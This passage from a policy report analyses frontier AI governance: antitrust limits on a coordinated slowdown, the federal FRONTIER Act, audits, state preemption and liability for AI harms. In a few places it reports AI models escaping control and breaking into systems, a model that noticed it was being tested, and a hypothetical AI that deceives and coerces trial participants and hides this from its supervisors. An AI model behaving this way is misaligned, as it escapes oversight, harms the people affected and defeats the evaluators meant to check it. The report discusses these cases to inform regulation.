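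Current and former enforcers of competition law were sceptical for different reasons. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and accused the companies of seeking barriers against challengers. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Joe Biden, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI.

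Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work. He cited the 2014 statement and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, his predecessor under Biden, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety.

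These comments are reassuring for a company that wants to warn its rivals about a vulnerability, but offer little to one that wants a joint limit on pace. Woodward and Kanter defended some safety work as lawful, but did not suggest that this includes an agreement to slow down. The companies also need support in Congress for an exemption, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

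In August, before Amodei's essay, Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill meant to keep fear of competition law from discouraging legitimate work on AI security. A company's lawyers may advise against a useful exchange even if the company would probably win in court. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, answers that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

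Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One admitted that fear of the law could discourage useful cooperation and suggested working through a standards organisation. Another worried that if officials could balance safety against competition, they might have to accept many other social goals as excuses. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not name those it quoted, so their answers are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each view is.

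### The Banks-Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a much narrower exemption than the companies were seeking in October. According to NDTV Profit, it would let AI companies share information about AI systems that escape human control, threats involving hacking or biology, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It would therefore protect warnings about dangerous behaviour that the 2015 cybersecurity law might not cover, but a joint limit on training would need separate permission.

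The senators tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had got it into the bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether it is still there.

The defence bill met opposition for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass a final bill by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. If they fail, the bill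 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the exemption's supporters will have to start again.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the federal court for northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

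The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They argue that the law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court told the engineers much the same in 1978.

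The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to support a lawsuit without facts that suggest they coordinated it. Public replies to an essay may be too vague to show an agreement, particularly as Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow. The plaintiffs also cite the statement that employees of frontier developers signed in July, but it called for government help and did not commit their employers. Lehane's account of private talks between three of the companies could help the plaintiffs more if those talks covered release dates or limits on training.

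Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI paused training several times in 2026, but it gave its own security problems as the reason. It would be hard to prove that subscribers would have had a better model sooner without the alleged agreement, or to put a price on the difference.

So far the reported disputes in the case have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which would take the claims against it out of court. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. The decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement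 would be illegal.

That month, four advocacy groups asked a California state court to stop the same companies and Meta from developing or releasing any new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Developers therefore face a claim that they are moving too fast as well as the claim that they agreed to slow down. A developer that slowed down on its own could meet part of the groups' demand without strengthening the claim that there was an agreement.

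### Would safety rules protect the leaders?

Ferguson's complaint about moats applies to laws as well as private agreements. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and tests over more revenue than a newcomer can. The American Conservative adds that a joint slowdown would let companies that are losing money cut their spending on training without worrying that a rival would overtake them. It also suggests that the real target may be open-weight models, which compete with the products of Anthropic and OpenAI.

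Companies have used safety rules against competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, recruited people to vote at a fire-safety association's annual meeting. Voters there rejected a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the association's model electrical code by 394 to 390. The steel producers said they were worried about fire and toxic fumes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under competition law.

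Such cases justify suspicion of the AI companies' proposals but do not prove that the proposals are a disguise. A better test is who has to obey the rule and whether a challenger can still catch up. Asking whether the companies gain from slowing down would not help much, because in Gan's model the best common pace maximises the developers' joint value, which is also what a cartel would aim for, yet it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe.

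A limit that applied only to today's leaders would give challengers time to catch up, so the leaders would have a reason to demand that everyone else slow down too. A group of private companies that tried to force outsiders to comply, for example by persuading chip suppliers not to serve them, would face much greater legal risk than one that limited only its own members.

Limiting what developers may discuss answers much of the objection to information sharing, because they can explain how an agent escaped without discussing prices or future products. The Banks-Schiff proposal takes this approach, but a scope narrow enough to be safe excludes the limits on training that Amodei wanted.

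Open membership helps if small companies and developers of open-weight models can join on the same terms as the leaders, see the same warnings and vote on standards. The steel producers packed an open vote, so the rules must also limit how many votes an industry can bring. Some information is too dangerous to give to everyone, and companies would be unlikely to share evidence of data theft with the suspect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

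A government convener could keep the discussion on safety and invite companies that the leading developers would rather leave out. But the government's informal approval would not make an agreement legal. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices and held that the scheme would have been illegal even if officials had known about it and tacitly approved it.

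The companies would need legal protection, and the Defense Production Act could provide some. It lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Extending it to a slowdown in AI might be difficult, and Trump, who would have to decide, has called fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX".

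A public rule would avoid the main legal problem, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need a promise from its rivals. Companies may lobby together for such a rule, a right that the Supreme Court recognised in 1961. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would require developers of the most capable models to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Companies that only use other developers' tools would have the lightest duties, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

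These duties could still favour incumbents, since a new developer would have to meet them as soon as its models became capable enough. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a safety plan and an outside review. A legal limit on capability or computing power would be harder to make fair, because it could preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect.

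## What safety standards must developers meet, and who checks?

California requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 2027. The European Union goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks their models create. The American state laws mostly let each developer decide how safe its models must be. Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only the Illinois law requires an outside audit. A bill in Congress would let the federal government set minimum safety standards and license the people who check whether developers meet them, but neither chamber has voted on it.

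### From a written standard to a legal duty

A safety standard can begin as a technical specification. For example, engineers might agree on how to test whether a model can break into a computer network and how to keep the test machines off the internet. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish such specifications, but companies do not have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

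A developer can copy the specification into its frontier safety framework. Outsiders then know what the developer intends to do, but it may change its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing. A legislature can limit that freedom by requiring each developer to follow its own published framework. The legislature can also set the required level of safety itself, for example by banning developers from testing hacking ability on a machine with an internet connection, whatever their frameworks allow.

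The difference matters when companies compete. Suppose one developer's framework requires six weeks of testing before release and its rival's requires two. If the law makes each follow its own framework, both comply, but the more careful one reaches customers a month later. It also runs more legal risk, because a regulator can enforce every extra promise it makes. Both disadvantages give developers a reason to keep their frameworks short and vague. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also leave the companies room to do less if rivals are less careful, and a law that only holds them to their frameworks would let them use that exception.

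If the government required every developer to test for six weeks, neither developer would gain by testing for only two. A rule that developers follow their own plans also applies to all of them, but it only stops them from breaking promises, so they can still compete by promising less.

To set a minimum safety standard, a government has to know what to require. If six weeks of mandatory testing missed the dangerous behaviour, every developer would lose a month for nothing. Published plans at least show officials what different companies do, so a law that enforces those plans can be a sensible start. Developers can also still race in anything the minimum does not cover. In Gan's model, developers that had to spend more on safety put all their remaining computing power into capability research.

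### The laws in Europe and the American states

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine state bills, international codes and company proposals up to June 2026. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The strictest state bills failed, and those that passed mostly resemble what leading companies already did. Such laws can bring careless developers up to common practice but do little to change what the leading companies do.

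The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to do harm across the EU market. These developers must "assess and mitigate" that risk, not just keep their promises about safety. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so Meta must show that it complies by other means. Under the code, a developer proposes its own limits for acceptable risk and justifies them to the European Commission's AI Office, which can disagree.

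The table sets the European rules beside two of the state laws and the federal bill.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Audit | Incident reporting | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates; no revenue threshold | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure; under the code, also write a framework | Not in the Act; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
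| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a framework and follow it; report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outsiders | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a framework and follow it; register with the state | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
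| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Publish a framework that meets a government minimum and follow it; register | Yearly for the middle tier; at least every six months by a licensed verifier for the top tier | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not law; most duties a year after enactment |

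Illinois's SB 315 imposes the same core duties as the other two state laws and also requires a third-party audit. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their bill after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached the governor.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, but some strong models would still fall below it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a third of the European threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model. The Commission also considers a wider range of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, whereas the American laws focus on disasters with dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

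Small differences in how laws define an incident can decide whether officials hear of an accident. California treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the federal bill would make any loss of control over a frontier model reportable. Nobody has reported any injury from the attack on Hugging Face, so California's loss-of-control clause would probably not have covered it, although another clause, on models that deceive their own developers, might have.

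California has also begun to legislate on AI auditors and assessors, with two laws signed in 2026. AB 1405 deals with the registration of AI auditors, and SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI developers.

These laws are hard to judge because there has been little enforcement. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and New York's law has yet to take effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and could rewrite it, answered that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act by themselves over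 long periods.

### What the federal bill would change

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would give developers more duties as they grow. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A licensed verifier would continuously assess those with spending above $10 billion and revenue above $5 billion.

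A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and would review those requirements every year. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power but not lower them, which is a flaw if training keeps getting more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. A new developer could then build an equally dangerous model without being covered by the law.

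The bill would have verifiers judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning precautions good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The comparison includes harm to outsiders, so the decision would account for the hazard externality. But a model with large enough benefits could pass despite a serious chance of disaster. The bill also doesn't explain how to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, so two honest verifiers could reach different answers.

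Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this flexibility. He argues that a law with detailed technical standards would become outdated, while licensed verifiers can judge whether a framework is adequate as capabilities and methods change. The drawback is that private organisations would write much of the real standard, in documents that the Under Secretary approves.

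It is also unclear what happens to a developer that falls short. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would fine a company for refusing access, skipping an assessment or misreporting its response, but it lists no fine for a company that receives a poor assessment, describes some modest repairs and carries on. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring repairs, and the bill has separate powers for emergencies. Without such rules, it is unclear whether a top-tier developer would have to act on an expert's assessment of its safety.

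On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. Politico reported that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Audits of automated research would fill a gap, because a developer that uses an unreleased model to build the next one has no release date to trigger a public report. The July bill covers internal use through summaries every three months and the verifier's assessments every six. But in Gan's scenario the second half of the takeoff lasts only three months, so the most dangerous progress could fit between two regular assessments. The bill would also make a verifier report within seven days of deciding that an earlier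 favourable finding no longer held, but that helps only if the verifier is watching closely enough to notice the change.

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trahan would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in compulsory frameworks for frontier developers but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

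### How an audit works

A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. Suppose the developer promised to investigate every serious security alert within 30 minutes. The auditor could pick a hundred alerts at random, check how long each response took, and interview the staff who were on duty. It could also set off a false alert at night to see who responds.

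In an *adequacy assessment*, the evaluator judges whether 30 minutes is fast enough. This requires knowing how quickly an agent can cause damage, and the evaluator may have to run its own tests on the model. A developer that follows a useless framework can still pass a compliance audit.

The federal bill uses both methods, with a yearly audit to check compliance and a licensed verifier to judge adequacy. The auditor and the verifier would both be entitled to unredacted access to records, systems and staff. To protect secrets, the developer could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. It could impose only narrow confidentiality rules on the verifier, which would have to describe in its report any limit on what it saw. Readers need that disclosure because a favorable report means little if the company withheld the most important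 information.

The developer would choose and pay the auditor under either method. Neither a developer nor its yearly auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result of the audit. A verifier would have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry before receiving a licence.

The verifier would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the company could not withhold bad findings from the government. The developer would have 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether they were enough. Within 30 days of the report, the public would get a summary and a redacted copy. The developer could remove trade secrets and security details but would have to say what kind of material it had removed and why. The Under Secretary could inspect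 the full version and overrule excessive redactions.

These rules are much more demanding than the White House Accord, which leaves the method and the publication of results to each company. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing in a June draft of the legislation.

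### Evaluator shopping

A company that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. If five qualified evaluators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a particular unsafe framework, a company that picks one at random will get it approved 10 per cent of the time. A company that privately sounds out all five and hires the most favourable will get it approved 41 per cent of the time, assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. This increase doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, and evaluators that want to be hired again have a further reason to be lenient.

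The clearest evidence on how to prevent this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

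Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and their plants cut pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Judging whether an AI company's safety framework is adequate is also far harder than measuring smoke, and two evaluators might honestly disagree.

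The federal bill includes part of this solution. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. But the bill does not require random re-checks or assign verifiers to companies. A regulator could add both, collect fees into a common fund, and publish a grade for each verifier based on how well its findings held up.

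Congress has considered assigned evaluators before, for credit ratings. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later failed. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board.

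AI has the added problem that few organisations have the necessary skill. Random assignment achieves little if only two or three evaluators exist. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The federal bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. It would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct. That might persuade more organisations to take on the work, but it would remove one reason to do it carefully.

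### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator can rely less on documents the company prepares for a visit. It can watch how staff respond to a real incident, follow a model through training and see internal deployment as it happens. But evaluators on site can still miss problems, as has happened with the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compares them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in its London office, although a federal regulator had about 65 examiners working at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had omitted the trading unit's results from some regular reports and that the examiners had not noticed.

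People who work beside a company's staff for years may also start to share their assumptions, so bank regulators rotate their lead examiners. AI evaluators face a stronger temptation to be lenient than bank examiners do, since frontier developers hire from the same small group of specialists and pay well. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have evaluated would help, though it would make evaluation less attractive as a career.

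Outside checks in 2026 produced some useful findings. METR and Redwood Research discovered a monitoring flaw at OpenAI that a reader of the company's safety framework could not have found. But outsiders still had to take the company's word on the most important point, that it had repaired the flaw.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into a different limit when Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published its report on testing the model, called a *system card*, in February 2026. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about how the model would behave in normal use without many more experiments. Better access alone would not have solved this, because the problem was the testing method.

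The federal government also tests models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. Government testers can see classified details about weapons that private evaluators cannot, but these agreements are voluntary.

### Can tests keep up?

Critics of standards can point to Apollo's experience. A law might require every developer to pass a test that new models have learned to recognise, and the public would then trust a result that meant little. In an Associated Press article republished by CityNews, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

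To keep testing methods current, the federal bill would require an organisation seeking a verifier's licence to explain how its tests will keep pace with new models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. These rules work only if somebody has invented a better method, and they cannot themselves create a reliable test for deception.

But much of what went wrong in 2026 could have been discovered without such a test. The September escape at OpenAI and the break-ins by Anthropic's models both involved badly configured systems. Evaluators can check network settings, access logs and the protection of trained parameters with existing computer security methods, so standards for these checks can be strict and specific now. Where tests cannot yet show whether a model is safe, evaluators should report that they don't know, and the law needs to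 specify whether the developer may continue.

### One national rule or many?

Technology companies complain that 50 states could write 50 different rulebooks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of the total would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it shows little about the cost of safety rules for a few frontier developers.

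Some laws do conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, pointed out at a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The frontier laws are much more alike. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day deadline, and one framework can generally satisfy both states. The burden would grow if states began to require different tests or auditors.

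Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some state AI laws as already overridden when they conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

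Political pressure has also blocked a state bill without a federal statute. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the Republican White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

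Preemption of state laws has been the hardest part of the federal bill to settle. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the ban. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel.

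The draft was then split into separate bills. Saxena reported in September that the general freeze would reach laws such as California's AB 2013, which makes developers summarise their training data. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause that would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause may also affect existing laws despite the word "new", since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it is aimed at. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

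Trahan's November outline would make the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling. State laws that protect people more than the federal one would remain in force, and federal law would override weaker ones. If any state went further, industry would lose the single set of rules it wants. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires faster reports and the federal law requires more detailed ones.

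A strong federal minimum might reduce the disagreement. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said at the panel that Congress should find the best state protections and match them. States would then have less reason to add their own. If a weak federal law barred states from setting stricter rules, developers everywhere would face only weak standards, and a state that noticed a new danger could not respond.

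### Compliance on paper

A company can also meet every formal duty and remain careless. It can publish a long framework, hold the required meetings and file reports that nobody reads. Stelling and colleagues found many companies' commitments too vague to check, and enforcing them by law does not make them clearer.

Adequacy assessments and surprise checks answer part of this objection, because they test the safeguards as well as the paperwork. The federal bill would also forbid developers from knowingly giving a false impression in their reports on new models, but it would protect reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees can expose problems that auditors miss, because they know which documents have nothing to do with daily work. California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but according to CSIS, New York's law does not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI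 Goes Federal* noted that the June federal draft contained such protection, but Trahan's summary of the July bill lists none.

Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine under California's law would be 0.02% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company $150 million. Under the federal bill, each additional day would count as a separate violation, so a company that shut out its verifier for a year could owe up to $365 million.

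Someone must also be willing to enforce the penalties. The federal bill would let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers, which would help if the administration in Washington was unwilling to sue. The federal attorney general could pause a state's case by suing over the same violation, but the state could resume it if the federal case ended without a binding decision on whether the developer had broken the law.

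## Can liability make developers pay for the risks they create?

Liability can make developers pay for many ordinary accidents, but it works poorly for disasters that would bankrupt them. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it can ignore any harm beyond its own worth. Awarding larger damages in smaller cases and requiring insurance could close some of this gap. Even perfect liability would not remove the commercial reward for being first.

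### What an injured person has to prove

*Negligence* means a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability on a machine mistakenly connected to the internet, and the model shuts down a hospital's computers. To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show that a reasonable developer would have checked the connection, that the check would have prevented the attack, and that the attack caused its loss.

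That is fairly easy when the mistake is this obvious. But if a model fails in a way nobody understands, the hospital still has to name a precaution that would have worked. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of research by the law professor Gabriel Weil, explains that under American law, choosing not to build the system does not count as such a precaution.

Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples. If courts added frontier AI to the list, the hospital would win even if the developer had taken every known precaution and the model had escaped through an undiscovered flaw. The hospital would still have to prove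 that this model did the damage.

*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Suppose the hospital buys an AI agent to calculate drug doses, and the agent confuses two units and gives a patient an overdose. The patient must prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In practice, many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design, which involves much of the same argument as whether it took reasonable care.

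The cause can be hard to prove under all of these rules. *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single agent often combines several models. If agents from several companies were active in the hospital's network, the hospital would need good records to know whom to sue. Many American courts also reject negligence claims from strangers who lost only money, which may be all a hacked business has lost.

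### Why the threat is weakest for the worst disasters

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers and governing bodies, but thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable. Liability is supposed to correct this mismatch. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and officials don't have to identify those precautions in advance.

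In one respect, strict liability is better than negligence at making developers pay for the risks they create. A developer that follows normal industry practice can usually defeat a negligence claim, so it gains little from inventing a better safeguard. Under strict liability, each accident it prevented would save it the damages. It would also have a reason to run fewer dangerous experiments, because each one adds to the damages it can expect to pay, however carefully its staff work.

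All of this assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose its work carries a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that does $1 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. It therefore ignores at least $900 million of the expected cost each year. A safeguard that removed the danger completely for $300 million a year would leave society $700 million a year better off on average, but shareholders $200 million a year worse off.

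Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could compensate the victims. But if such disasters are very unlikely, most of the expected harm comes from ordinary accidents, which ordinary damages can deal with.

Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a liability bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, but that many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $300 billion and $60 billion.

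Their valuations have risen steeply since, but victims might not be able to collect that value. It depends on expected profits and on staff who can leave, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe might lose both. Victims could therefore hope for at most the $100 billion in the illustration.

### Damages for what nearly happened

Weil proposes collecting the missing money earlier, in smaller cases. Courts would add *punitive damages*, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a system caused limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe.

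In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using this system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each another $20 million.

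The example leaves out that the developer pays only if the smaller failure happens and somebody wins a lawsuit over it, so before the trial, its expected payment is less than $2 billion. To correct for this, the court would have to divide the award by the chance that both happen.

The company in the earlier illustration ignores $0.9 billion of expected harm a year. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a smaller case that reveals the same danger. An award of $18 billion would close the gap, because 5 per cent of $18 billion is $0.9 billion. The company could afford to pay this about once in 20 years, in addition to ordinary compensation. If claimants won only half of these cases, the award would have to be $36 billion. If the yearly chance of a smaller case were below 0.9 per cent, the required award would exceed the company's worth and the method would fail.

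American law does not currently allow such awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving system. Those punitive damages were less than five times the compensation, while an $18 billion award on top of $10 million in compensation would be 1,800 times.

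The nearest precedent is a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. A statute could remove the requirement of malice and give companies notice, though it would still have to satisfy the constitutional limit on punitive damages.

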